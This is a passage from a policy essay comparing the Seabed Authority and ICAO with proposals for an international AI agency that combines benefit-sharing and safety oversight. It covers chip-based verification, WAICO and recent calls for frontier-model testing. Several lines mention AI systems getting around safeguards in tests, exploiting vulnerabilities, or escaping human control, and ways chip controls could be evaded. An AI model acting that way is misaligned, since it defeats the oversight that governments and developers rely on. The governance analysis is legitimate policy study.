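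The Seabed Authority has never approved a commercial mine. It has issued 31 exploration contracts to 21 companies and government bodies, according to *Nations Meeting in Jamaica Urged to Maintain Deep-Sea Mining Moratorium* (2026), a press release from the Center for Biological Diversity, a campaign group. Many of the contracts cover the Clarion-Clipperton Zone between Hawaii and Mexico, where lumps of rock containing nickel, cobalt, copper and manganese lie on the seabed.

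The Authority's 172 members are the parties to the Convention on the Law of the Sea, including the EU. They meet in an Assembly, which elects a Council of 36. A company needs a member state to sponsor its application. A commission of 41 experts reviews the application and advises the Council, which must accept a favourable recommendation unless two-thirds of those voting reject it, including a majority within each of the Council's main interest groups. These rules favour approval, even apart from financial considerations.

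The Authority can also become a miner, because the Convention provides for a commercial arm, the Enterprise, which would mine and sell minerals on behalf of all countries. The Enterprise has first refusal on areas the Authority has set aside, and could work there in a joint venture with a private company. If the Enterprise began mining, the Authority would be regulating its own business.

The Authority currently gets most of its money from members' contributions and some from company fees. An applicant for an exploration contract pays $500,000, and contractors pay a yearly charge toward the cost of supervising them. The Assembly approved a two-year budget of about $30.7 million for 2027 and 2028, including the Enterprise's share, so one application fee equals about 3% of a year's budgeted spending. The Authority has to spend much of that fee on handling the application, and a new contract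 makes only a small difference to its finances.

Royalties could have a much larger effect. Under Article 173 of the Convention, the Authority first pays its running costs. It can then share the remaining money among countries, or use it to finance the Enterprise or compensate developing countries whose mines on land lose business. Members must contribute only until the Authority has enough money from other sources.

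If a mine sold $1 billion of metal a year and paid a 5% royalty, the Authority would receive $50 million, more than three times its yearly budget. (Both figures are invented, as the members have not agreed on rates.) After the Authority's costs, about $35 million would remain, or roughly $200,000 for each member if shared equally. The secretariat would have secure funding for the first time, but the money would make little difference to a typical government.

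The organisation would welcome secure funding. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's account of the July meetings, *Summary report, 13–31 July 2026* (2026), records that 49 members were at least two years behind with their contributions and that six of these had never paid. Preparing for mining also makes the organisation grow before any royalties arrive. Japan said it was hard to approve budget increases for the start of mining when nobody knew the date, and France called a 16% rise excessive.

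Some members would lose money if the Authority approved seabed mining. Oceans North, a conservation group, cited an economic study which estimated that mines on land would lose $1.9 billion in a peak year of seabed mining, far more than the Authority would earn. The group added that South Africa, Indonesia, the Philippines and the Democratic Republic of the Congo could each lose hundreds of millions of dollars a year in mining taxes. The Authority could not fully compensate these countries and still have money left to share.

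This may help explain why the prospect of royalties has not won over the membership. By the end of July 2026, 46 countries supported a moratorium or a pause on deep-sea mining. Those with the strongest interest in approval are the companies, the countries that sponsor them, governments that want the metals, and perhaps the secretariat. The promise to share benefits with everyone has given most countries too little money to care about, so it has probably biased them less than critics of a mixed mandate might fear.

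### The dispute over Michael Lodge

Michael Lodge led the Authority's secretariat from 2017 to 2024. Environmental groups and some diplomats accused him of pushing for mining when he should have been neutral. In March 2023 a senior German official wrote to him to complain that he had taken sides against governments that wanted to slow the process. Lodge rejected the accusation as unsubstantiated and said the secretariat was carrying out its mandate impartially.

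He could point out that the Convention requires the Authority to organise mining, so working to finish the rules was part of his job. But it also requires the Authority to protect the sea, and governments were still arguing over how much protection was enough. Even without a vote, a secretary-general who favours one side can influence the result through the drafts, the timetable and the advice that small delegations receive.

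In August 2024 the members elected Leticia Carvalho, a Brazilian oceanographer, by 79 votes to Lodge's 34. She promised to restore neutrality, according to PINA's *New head of UN deep-sea mining regulator vows to restore neutrality* (2024), and took office in January 2025.

Complaints continued, but some now came from the other side. In July 2026 Carvalho put a proposal on the Assembly's agenda to ask the Authority's court for an advisory opinion on claims to seabed minerals. Several governments said members should lead such a process, and one observer group that wanted the mining rules finished said the item should never have been on the agenda. Earth Negotiations Bulletin also describes a dispute about management. Former staff whom the Authority dismissed in January 2025 have taken legal action, and members discussed 19 such cases. The finance committee complained of a lack of transparency,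 while Carvalho insisted that the secretariat had followed the rules.

The dispute over Lodge is weak evidence that money biased the Authority, because there were no royalties to collect and the members approved no mines while he was in charge. But it does show how a mixed mandate makes neutrality hard to define. Supporters of mining can argue that a secretary-general who urges governments to hurry is being loyal to the Convention, and opponents can argue the same about one who urges delay.

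### Unfinished rules and a rival regulator

The Authority adopted its first rules for exploration in 2000, but still has none for commercial mining. In 2021 Nauru, which sponsors a subsidiary of the Canadian firm The Metals Company, invoked a clause that gave the Council two years to finish the mining rules. The Council missed the deadline, and in July 2025 it finished a line-by-line reading of all 107 draft regulations without reaching agreement (Bottollier-Depois, 2025, *New deep sea mining rules lack consensus despite US pressure*).

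A year later the Council worked through a third revised draft. Members had moved closer to agreement on some questions, such as how to tell which country really controls a mining company, but had not settled the payments, the environmental limits, who pays for damage, or how to share the proceeds. The Council asked for a draft timetable by the end of October 2026, with written comments due by the end of December, and will discuss the rules again in March 2027.

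The Metals Company has meanwhile turned to the United States, which never joined the Convention. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to speed up permits for seabed mining, including in international waters, under a 1980 US law. The company then applied for permits through its US subsidiary. Many of the Authority's members consider mining in international waters under US permits illegal. The US government replies that the Convention's mining rules do not bind countries that have not joined it.

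Two conservation groups sued in September 2026 over the US government's certification of The Metals Company's exploration application. They say officials withheld documents the public had a right to see (Center for Biological Diversity, *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit*, 2026). The company expects a decision on its licence and mining permit by mid-December (Marine Technology News, *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month*, 2026).

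The company's subsidiaries in Nauru and Tonga still hold exploration contracts from the Authority. In 2025 the Council ordered an inquiry into whether contractors were breaking their obligations, and the two subsidiaries sued the Authority over it. EJIL: Talk!'s *Institutional Discretion, Due Process and the Common Heritage of Humankind* (2026) calls their suits the first contentious cases before the Seabed Disputes Chamber. On 18 July 2026 the judges told the Authority to follow due process and explain its questions to the companies, but left the main dispute for later. Two days later the Council extended the Nauru subsidiary's contract. Several governments stressed that the extension did not prejudge the inquiry, while Greenpeace warned that companies could take a lack of consequences as permission to mine outside the Authority's rules.

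### Why the two mandates create different pressures

When an airliner crashes, the victims are the industry's own customers, and the news spreads within hours. Passengers can avoid the airline, and insurers can raise its premiums. When a mining machine smothers sea life four kilometres down, no customers are hurt, and years may pass before anyone measures the damage. Buyers cannot tell seabed cobalt from any other cobalt, but some have tried to put pressure on the industry. In 2021 BMW, Volvo, Google and Samsung SDI said they would not use deep-sea minerals until scientists understood the risks better. The draft mining rules could make companies pay for harm, but in July 2026 the members were still debating which damage to cover. Observers wanted coastal states and Indigenous peoples to be able to claim compensation.

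ICAO's record on climate change suggests that, even within one agency, it matters who suffers the harm. Under the 1997 Kyoto Protocol, developed countries were to work through ICAO to limit emissions from international flights. ICAO's members did not agree on a worldwide offsetting scheme until 2016. Disputes between rich and poor countries caused much of the delay, but airlines also had much less to fear from a warmer climate than from a crash. The argument that a promoter will look after safety is convincing only for harms that hurt the industry's business.

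ICAO also loses no income when it gives a country a bad audit score. Its Assembly sets the regular budget, and member states pay shares that depend mostly on their wealth and partly on how much their airlines fly. A country that fails an audit may even ask ICAO for more assistance. The Seabed Authority, by contrast, would lose money every time it delayed or stopped a mine once royalties begin. Its members could reduce this conflict by continuing to pay for the secretariat and putting all royalties into a separate fund. Officials' salaries would then not depend on mining, although governments that received money from the fund might still press them to approve more mines.

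Outsiders can also see much more of ICAO's results. The Seabed Authority's expert commission does most of its work in private, and observers complained that the Council settled several decisions in July 2026 in closed meetings. The commission has named contractors whose performance needed attention, and the Council welcomed this and asked the secretariat to keep naming them in its yearly report. This is a useful start, but outsiders learn less from a name in a report than from scores they can compare.

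Publicity also works only if someone acts on it. A country that supervises its airlines poorly risks losing business, because other governments can bar those airlines from their airports. In seabed mining, a company that finds the Authority too slow or too strict may be able to go to the United States instead. Members of the Authority could respond by refusing to buy or process the metal, but in July 2026 they had not even agreed on what to ask their own court about it.

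## Proposed AI agencies that would share benefits and set safety rules

The law of the sea requires the Seabed Authority to share the income from a resource that few countries could exploit alone. Several proposals for an international AI agency start from a similar problem. A few companies, mostly in the United States and China, build frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time), and other governments want some of the benefits. Benefit-sharing would give them access to the technology, its products or the income it earns. Some proposals would have one agency both share benefits and set safety rules, while others would give these tasks to separate bodies.

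### Chesterman's bargain and the calls of 2023

In *Weapons of Mass Disruption*, the legal scholar Simon Chesterman (2021) proposed an International Artificial Intelligence Agency modeled on the IAEA, two years before the idea became popular. The countries furthest ahead in AI would accept limits on its most dangerous uses because they know that others will eventually catch up. The rest would accept the same limits in exchange for a share of the technology's benefits.

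Chesterman gives far more detail about the limits than about the benefits. He compares the language of "Atoms for Peace" with that of "AI for Good", a series of conferences that the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, has held since 2017. But he does not describe a programme of training, equipment or money.

On safety, states would have to keep AI under human control. They would ban autonomous weapons that lack such control, and systems that pose a real risk of escaping it. They would also have to stop anyone from deploying a system that nobody can trace to an owner, operator or manufacturer. The agency would write safety standards, collect information about untraceable systems and coordinate the response to emergencies. Chesterman does not expect governments to report their own emergencies promptly, since the Soviet Union at first kept quiet about Chernobyl.

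He names no benefit that the agency would withhold from a country that crossed one of these lines. He credits the IAEA's small Board with making that agency more effective, and he would add ways for companies, academics and activists to take part in running the AI agency. He also wants a national AI ombudsperson who is independent of government and industry, partly to avoid capture, but he does not ask for the international agency to be as independent of industry.

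The idea spread in 2023. In *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), Ho, Barnhart and colleagues cite several proposals from that spring, including one by three leaders of OpenAI and another by The Elders, a group of former statesmen who wanted countries to cooperate on AI's benefits as well as its risks. Haydn Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, writes in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024) that the Pope and the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, also called for an "IAEA for AI", but he complains that nobody backed the phrase with a substantive plan at the time.

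Belfield lists three main criticisms of the idea. Critics say that governments did not agree on the dangers of AI as they had on those of nuclear weapons, that software is harder to control than uranium, and that the IAEA failed. Belfield replies that tests of new models will provide evidence of the dangers, that training a frontier model requires huge and visible data centres, and that by most assessments the IAEA is a success. He does not include the conflict between promotion and safety among the main criticisms.

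*Can a dual mandate be a model for the global governance of AI?* (Law and Ho, 2023) examines what AI governance can learn from the IAEA's mission to both promote and control nuclear technology. It cites Roehrlich's history of the agency and studies of nuclear assistance by Fuhrmann and by Brown and Kaplow. The assistance studies concern weapons, so they offer little guidance on how promoting AI would affect efforts to prevent accidents.

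### Separate bodies for access and safety

Ho and colleagues, who include researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and several universities, list eight functions that international bodies might perform, including distributing AI and setting safety standards. They then outline four institutions and assign these two functions to different ones. The other two institutions would build scientific consensus and carry out safety research.

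The proposed access body, called the Frontier AI Collaborative, would be a partnership between governments and companies. It would buy or develop AI systems for countries that the market serves badly, at fair prices and in forms that suit local languages and needs. It would also train people and build infrastructure, because a model is of little use without them. One precedent is Gavi, an alliance that negotiates bulk vaccine contracts for poor countries.

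The safety body, the Advanced AI Governance Organization, would write standards, help countries apply them and perhaps check compliance. Its assistance would be only for safety, like that of the IAEA's Model Project on radiation protection. This assistance could also widen access to AI. Ho and colleagues point out that developers may be unwilling to export powerful AI to countries with unsuitable rules, so a country that improves its rules may find it easier to buy the technology.

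Governments could link the two by letting a country join the Collaborative only if it took part in the safety regime. They could also refuse to import AI from places the safety body had not certified, much as they can with foreign aircraft.

A separate access body would still have to do safety work. The most capable models have many uses, some of them harmful, and the Collaborative could spread them to people who would misuse them. Ho and colleagues say it would need strict security and might have to exclude some states. They also consider merging some of their proposed institutions, such as the Collaborative and the safety research project, but do not discuss merging the Collaborative with the Governance Organization. They do not argue that their grouping of the functions is the best one.

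*Global AI Governance and the United Nations* uses these four models to sort other proposals, and finds that world leaders most often seem to suggest some version of the Governance Organization. If that is right, many people who call for an AI agency are thinking mainly of its safety function. The article also warns the UN against creating a very broad agency without a specific mandate.

Bayer (2025) also proposes a narrow mandate, with the European Union leading an organisation that deals only with catastrophic risks from frontier AI, including loss of control and use by rogue actors. Bayer hopes that governments with different values could still agree on a task this limited.

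### Belfield's agency with a mixed mandate

Belfield explicitly adopts the IAEA's mixed mandate in a paper dated September 2024 and posted in 2025. His proposed International AI Agency would develop standards for frontier AI, monitor and inspect the companies that build it, and promote research, access and benefit-sharing.

Belfield's agency would "accelerate and enlarge" the contribution of frontier AI to peace, health and prosperity, wording he borrows from Article II of the IAEA's Statute. But he changes the other half of the article, which concerns only military use of the IAEA's own assistance. His agency would have to ensure, as far as it could, that nobody developed or deployed frontier AI in an unsafe or insecure way. This duty is much larger because it covers the whole industry, not just the projects the agency assists. It also makes the agency's mandate promotion and safety, rather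 than promotion and safeguards.

The plan bases its authority over companies on the IAEA's safeguards work. Belfield writes that the IAEA monitors the safety and security of power plants to make sure companies and states comply with agreed rules. That is roughly true of the agency's checks on nuclear material, but states can decline its safety reviews.

He expects the agency to grow out of existing cooperation, in five phases:

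1. National AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test AI models, evaluate the next generation of frontier models for dangers such as help with biological weapons.
2. The institutes share data and methods through their international network. Once they agree on the best way to run a test and their governments require it, that method becomes a standard.
3. Governments use the regular AI summits to agree on levels of risk and the precautions each level requires, such as stronger protection against theft of a model.
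4. Monitoring begins. Officials check whether companies have kept their published promises, and try out remote methods that could show how a company is using its chips without revealing what they compute.
5. Auditors visit the largest data centres and inspect randomly chosen chips for tampering.

None of these phases starts an assistance programme. Belfield says the agency could help countries with skills and computing infrastructure, and set joint priorities for projects that use AI for the public good. He does not explain how it would choose projects or pay for them.

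The incentive he develops in detail is access to advanced AI chips. Under a separate treaty, the Secure Chips Agreement, exporting countries would sell large quantities of these chips only to states that the agency had found compliant. A country that wanted to host a frontier data centre would first have to align its regulations with the agency's standards and accept monitoring. Exporting governments would block the sale until the agency certified that the country complied.

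The treaty would start with a registry that gave each chip a unique identity and recorded every transfer. Reports from as few as six companies might be enough to set it up. Auditors would then check a random sample. If 2% of registered chips had been smuggled elsewhere, auditors who checked 200 would find at least one missing about 98% of the time.

Timing a chip's reply to a coded message could also verify its location. A signal takes at least about 50 milliseconds to travel from Frankfurt to Beijing and back, so if a chip that should be in Frankfurt had been moved to Beijing, its reply would arrive too late.

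Belfield thinks the threat to withhold chips would last, because chips go out of date within a few years and countries cannot usefully stockpile them. The restrictions would cover less than 1% of high-end chips and would not affect ordinary computing. However, he assumes the best models will continue to need far more computing power than older ones. He admits there would be much less reason to adopt the plan if better algorithms removed that need.

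Companies would sell the chips and exporting governments would control the sales, but who could buy them would depend on the agency's verdict. An agency with a duty to widen access to AI would therefore also decide which countries were safe enough to have it. That decision would matter far more to those countries than an IAEA safety review.

Belfield expects the agency to consist of US allies, without China. He cites US-Chinese rivalry, Chinese objections to American export controls, and Western fears of espionage. He also concedes that the chip treaty could seem to divide countries unfairly into haves and have-nots, and that large importers such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates might resent it. The agency would thus be responsible for spreading benefits worldwide, although its members would all come from one side of the US-Chinese divide.

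### Certifying countries instead of companies

Robert Trager, one of Ho's co-authors, and colleagues proposed an International AI Organisation in 2023. Belfield describes it as the closest substantive alternative to his own plan. The organisation would certify jurisdictions (countries or other territories with their own laws) and leave them to supervise AI companies. ICAO's audits of national aviation authorities work in a similar way.

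Belfield's agency would look at companies and data centres directly, and might eventually inspect them. He considers this a difference of degree from what Trager and colleagues propose. His agency would also certify national regulations before a country could import chips, so inspections would add a second check to the one in their proposal.

He also sees a difference in treaty support. The Non-Proliferation Treaty reinforces the IAEA's checks by restricting nuclear exports to states without safeguards, and the chip treaty would reinforce his agency's checks in the same way. ICAO and the other models for the International AI Organisation have no such treaty, although the risk of airline bans gives ICAO's audits some force.

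### What countries could share, and why

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025) describes three broad forms of benefit-sharing. Countries or companies could share the resources for developing AI, such as chips, data and skilled staff. They could give access to finished systems, through an app, a paid connection to a company's servers, or a model that anyone can download. Or they could share money, such as part of a company's profits or the tax on them. Money would not necessarily give a country the ability to build or misuse a powerful model, but chips and training could.

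Supporters also want different things from benefit-sharing. Some hope to speed up growth in poorer countries, where expensive computing and unreliable internet access may delay the gains from AI. Others want these countries to be able to develop and regulate AI themselves, without depending on a few foreign suppliers. Leading AI states may want allies, customers and support for their safety rules.

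Only the last of these motives gives a strong reason to attach conditions. Dennis and colleagues suggest that leading states could offer access in return for following common safety standards, which a government might otherwise ignore to help its own industry. But if the aim of sharing is to make a country more independent, conditions can defeat it. The country could end up more dependent if a provider required its government to use only the provider's cloud computing services, or stopped sharing after the country had come to rely on it.

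Sharing might also slow the race to build powerful AI, because a country that expects to benefit from someone else's model has less reason to rush out a dangerous one of its own. However, Dennis and colleagues warn that sharing the technology itself could bring a lagging country close enough to the leader to make racing worthwhile. They also raise the possibility that benefit-sharing is unnecessary, because companies may spread AI quickly by selling it.

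Cullen O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" proposes sharing benefits with conditions attached. A coalition of states, probably led by the United States, would regulate AI at home and keep high-risk models from spreading to countries outside the coalition. According to wrtaigovernance's newsletter post *Sharing the AI Windfall*, members would share benefits that "compensate for the burdens associated with regulation".

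The *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025), which Oxford's Martin AI Governance Initiative published that December, defines benefit-sharing as the fair distribution of AI's opportunities and gains "under conditions of safety". Under this definition, giving a country a dangerous model would not count as sharing a benefit. The framework's three pillars are transferring technology and skills, redistributing economic gains, and preventing dangerous capabilities from spreading. The first two are familiar from the IAEA and the Seabed Authority.

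The proposals differ most in how they connect the two functions.

| Proposal | Benefits offered | Safety duties | Link between them | Body in charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chesterman | Peaceful uses of AI, with no programme specified | Human control, traceable systems, emergency reporting | A general bargain between leading states and the rest | One agency |
| Ho and colleagues | Models, training and infrastructure | Common standards, possibly monitoring | Access could depend on joining the safety regime | Separate access and safety bodies |
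| Belfield | Chips, plus help with skills and computing | Certified national rules, monitoring and audits | Exporters sell chips only to compliant states | One agency, with a separate chip treaty |
| O'Keefe | Benefits that offset the cost of regulation | National safety rules and non-proliferation | Coalition members receive the benefits | A coalition, probably US-led |
| Bayer | None in the core mandate | Preventing catastrophes from frontier AI | None | An EU-led organisation |

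### The World AI Cooperation Organization

In July 2026, twenty-nine countries signed a treaty in Shanghai to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), as Stan (2026) reported in *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*. China had proposed the organization a year earlier and will host its headquarters. The founding members include Russia, Brazil, Serbia, Cuba, ten African countries and twelve Asian ones, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization*.

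Like the IAEA, WAICO has a mandate that covers both development and safety. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) summarises the agreement's aims as promoting international cooperation and global governance, and ensuring the "healthy, orderly development" of AI in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction".

According to a more practical list from RCC, an organisation of communications authorities from former Soviet countries, WAICO is to increase access to AI technologies and services and promote safe, ethical and trustworthy AI. Its main functions include harmonising technical standards, making different systems work together and supporting open-source AI, which anyone can download and adapt. Common standards can make AI safer, but they can also just make it easier to sell. The list does not mention testing frontier models or checking whether members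 follow safety rules.

At the launch, Xi Jinping presented the organisation as an answer to the Global South's call. Guterres said there that a handful of countries or companies could not govern AI and that "every nation needs a seat at the table", according to Botswana Daily News' *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) records that eight more countries, including Vietnam, Iran and Tanzania, signed the WAICO agreement at the end of July. In November China ratified the agreement, and its foreign ministry counted 38 founding members. *China Ratifies Its New World AI Cooperation Organization, With 38 Founding Members* (Mchunu, 2026) reports that the ministry wants the organisation to focus on practical cooperation and building skills and capacity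 in the Global South. WAICO's early work will therefore probably resemble the IAEA's technical cooperation more than its safety reviews.

### The appeals for oversight

A different group of governments called for stricter control in September. Their text, published as the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), acknowledges that AI could improve lives, advance science and strengthen economies. It also warns that capable AI systems have recently got around the safeguards in tests and exploited vulnerabilities.

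The leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission want mandatory testing of frontier models and raise the possibility of an international body to set standards and verify compliance, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026). Such a body would have the safety function that WAICO largely lacks. But neither the United States nor China joined the call (The Hague Insider, *21 countries across Europe, Africa, Asia and Australia push for tougher AI*, 2026), so the body would begin without the two countries whose companies it would most need to test.

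A smaller group of six countries and ten companies signed a declaration in Paris in November, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). Its text, in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), calls for AI that is "safe, secure, useful, and widely available to all", and says that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone. The signatories promised to have outside testing "where appropriate" and to share warnings about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. They want both safety and wide access, but their promises on both are weaker than those an agency's members would have to make.

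The UN could still bring benefit-sharing and safety rules together. In January the NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) proposed a single roadmap for the UN's new forum on AI. One part would create a common framework for evaluating frontier models, and another would link governance to fair access. Governments would negotiate the details in annexes, so they could cover both subjects in one agreement and still give the work to several organisations.

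On 23 November Guterres asked countries to agree within a year on a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). Four months earlier he had welcomed an organisation whose main attraction is the access it offers. The governments that would fund the framework and the organisation may have to choose between them, which Guterres has not had to do.

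### Two functions and two sets of members

For now, one group of countries is working mainly on promotion and another mainly on safety. China leads WAICO, whose agreement mentions both, though its announced work is mainly about access and cooperation. The September call, which does not include China, is mainly about testing and oversight. The United States belongs to neither group. Chesterman warned in 2021 that organising AI cooperation around the rich democracies of the OECD, in a way that seemed meant to exclude China, could split the world's approach to AI.

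Benefit-sharing is also further along than safety verification. The organisation for sharing AI has a treaty and a headquarters city, while a joint statement mentions the body for verifying safety only as a possibility. Belfield expected testing and standards to come first and benefit-sharing later.

Neither the Chinese ministry's summary nor Stanciuc's account of the September call lists passing safety tests as a condition of WAICO's help. A government could therefore join WAICO, refuse the mandatory testing that the 21 leaders want, and still receive training and technology.

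## Which of the arguments hold for an AI agency

A government has little reason to accept safety tests if it can get AI technology without passing them. It might accept them from an agency that offered the tests and the technology together, which is the main attraction of a mixed mandate for AI. But the four arguments for such a mandate come from nuclear experience, and AI differs from nuclear power in ways that weaken most of them.

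### Objections to the nuclear comparison

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, and collects the usual objections. Belfield answers two of them, that people disagree about AI's dangers and that software is difficult to detect and control. Critics also point out that AI has uses across the whole economy, that private companies do most of the research, whereas governments ran the early nuclear programmes, and that AI changes faster than international institutions can respond.

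Hatz replies that the differences can be instructive, since it is useful to know if a policy that worked for nuclear technology would fail for AI. This is a good defence of studying nuclear history, but it gives less support for copying the IAEA's mandate.

Because AI has so many uses, companies already sell it almost everywhere, so an AI agency would have less to offer than the IAEA had in the 1950s. Making access conditional on safety would also be harder, because members disagree about the dangers and would first have to agree on what counts as safe. The IAEA takes two to three years to write a safety standard, and if an AI agency took as long, companies may have replaced the models the standard covered by the time it was finished.

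The objection about detection only partly holds. Hatz cites Baker's argument that governments could verify AI agreements about as well as nuclear ones if they focused on the chips. But focusing on chips would not help them find a trained model that someone had already copied, and it works only while dangerous models still need a lot of chips.

### Whether the same experts could do both jobs

A few companies hold much of the expertise in frontier AI, and outsiders depend on those companies for access to it. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, which METR published in November 2026, explains that Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic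 removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because that evidence could help other developers move faster.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* announces a plan to place evaluators from several outside organisations inside the company, with access comparable to that of its own risk staff. An international agency would need similar access and people able to use it, who are expensive to hire. Dennis and colleagues report that top researchers at leading companies can earn more than $1 million a year, several times the average cost of an IAEA employee.

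Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (*Governing dual-use technologies*, 2024) suggest that an agency may need to do more than police the industry to attract technical staff, who may prefer projects with a positive and inventive purpose. This supports a mixed mandate. An engineer might accept lower pay to spend half the week building a system for detecting epidemics and the other half testing models. But a safety body could also offer inventive work, such as finding new ways to test models, so it might not need a promotional role to recruit.

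Most benefit-sharing calls for different skills from safety work. About a third of the world's population has no reliable internet access, and Dennis and colleagues regard cables, mobile towers and affordable devices as a foundation for other benefit-sharing. An agency that took on this work would hire telecoms engineers, purchasing officers and teachers, few of whom could judge whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon.

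The skills overlap more when an agency runs a shared computing service. Its staff would have to notice when a customer was using the service to train a dangerous model, and what they learned could improve the safety rules. Staff who adapt models to local languages would also learn how well the models' safeguards work after the changes. In these jobs, promotion and safety work probably help each other, as defenders of the IAEA say they do in reactor planning.

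But a mixed mandate could also make inspections harder. Dennis and colleagues list information about training methods among the things leading countries could share, and inspectors would learn the same kind of information. A company that redacts its secrets from a trusted evaluator's report would be even more nervous about an agency with another department assigned to spread AI know-how. The IAEA's founders faced a similar fear that inspectors would steal trade secrets. An AI agency could restrict what its departments share with each other, but its staff would then learn less from each other.

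Safety institutes can share experts without a mandate to promote AI. Belfield suggests that one national institute could specialise in how models work internally and another in biological risks. The British and American institutes have agreed to explore staff exchanges and to run at least one joint test. The scarcity of experts is therefore a fairly weak argument for combining promotion and safety in one AI agency, except where the agency supplies computing power or models directly.

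### Who would join for chips and models

Many countries have good reason to want what an AI agency could offer. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a finding that only 30 countries host public cloud regions with the kind of chips AI needs. The United States has roughly three-quarters of the world's capacity in large clusters of these chips, and China has about 15%.

The main weakness of the argument is that the two countries with about nine-tenths of the capacity don't need an agency's help to build powerful AI. The nuclear bargain could work despite a similar imbalance because the leading powers wanted to stop other countries from getting weapons, and those countries wanted assistance. With AI, the most capable and possibly most dangerous models come from companies in the leading countries. If fifty developing countries joined an agency to get chips, their membership would not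 give the agency the right to test a model trained in California or Beijing.

Their membership would still have some value. Belfield worries about "compute havens", countries that would let companies train models without oversight. A country that depends on the agency for chips would have a reason not to become one.

Joining a treaty does not guarantee compliance either. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) supports peaceful chemistry and inspects for weapons. Syria joined the chemical weapons treaty in 2013 but continued to use them, and the OPCW suspended its rights in 2021. The treaty against biological weapons has 187 parties but no formal inspections. Wasil and colleagues describe how the Soviet Union, while a party to it, ran a secret weapons programme that employed more than 50,000 people.

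How much a country gains by joining also depends on what it could get elsewhere. In early 2025, moderate use of a leading model through a paid connection cost about $18 a month, which Dennis and colleagues put at 9% of average income in India and 17% in Ethiopia. A subsidy would clearly have helped, but prices are falling. According to Gomes, the cost of running a model as good as GPT-3.5, which OpenAI released in 2022, fell more than 280-fold in about two years. People will want newer models, but an agency that subsidised only basic access would soon have little to withhold.

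Countries can also use open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and adapt. The Chinese company DeepSeek released one in January 2025 that it said rivalled leading American models, although US export controls had limited its access to chips. By February 2026 another Chinese family of models, Qwen3.5, included versions small enough to run on local machines. Chinese chips could be another alternative. Belfield wrote in 2024 that an independent Chinese supply chain was years or even decades away, but a health ministry doesn't need the best chips to run a medical chatbot.

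These alternatives weaken the threat to withhold access. In the earlier example, the burden of complying with safety rules exceeded a state's safety gains by 5, and assistance was worth 10. If the state can get something worth 6 elsewhere, the agency's offer is worth only 4 more. Because 4 is less than 5, the state would not comply even if it were certain that the agency would otherwise refuse to assist it.

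### How much leverage chips still provide

The strongest proposals rely on chips because a country cannot download them. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) casts some doubt on this approach. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that better algorithms account for most of the recent growth in what models can do. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, which Belfield had described as the emerging threshold for closer government scrutiny. An agency that looked only for training runs above that threshold would have missed these models.

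The next day, *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, called this "really bad news" for agreements that depend on verifying computing power. Another user, Vladimir_Nesov, replied that the statement covered most of the models and that the largest ones had probably used more. If the strongest model took 3 × 10²⁶ operations and newer methods are three times as efficient, a developer would still need 10²⁶ to match it. Those figures are guesses, but Vladimir_Nesov is right that the number of operations needed can fall and still be very large.

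If a chip completes 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, roughly 29,000 such chips would need 100 days to complete 10²⁶ operations. Very few countries could assemble that many chips without help or without anyone noticing. But if methods became three times as efficient every year, about 3,200 chips could train an equally capable model in the same time two years later. Gomes mentions a smuggling network that moved at least $160 million of Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025, which is about 5,300 chips at $30,000 each.

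Kaplan does not conclude that chips have stopped mattering, and calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, supports this with a model in which progress in AI software is proportional to

L^0.55 × C^0.45,

where L is research labour, human or AI, and C is the computing power for experiments. If two countries have equal research labour but one has a tenth of the computing power, it progresses at 0.1^0.45, or about 35%, of the other's speed. This is only one possible model, and Tadepalli uses it to study a single company, but it illustrates why researchers with few chips fall behind.

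They may also gain less from other people's discoveries. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that some new methods help much more in large training runs than in small ones. In his invented example, a method makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10²⁰ operations and 4 times as efficient at 10²⁵.

Chips therefore still give an agency leverage over a state that wants to compete with the leading developers, but much less over a state or group that would be satisfied with a capability the leaders had two years earlier. If that capability was already dangerous, the threat to withhold chips will eventually fail to contain it.

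### Whether one developer's accident would hurt the others

Belfield expects common safety rules to increase public trust in AI and give the industry stability, much as he thinks they did for nuclear power. An agency that wanted AI to spread would then have its own reason to care about safety.

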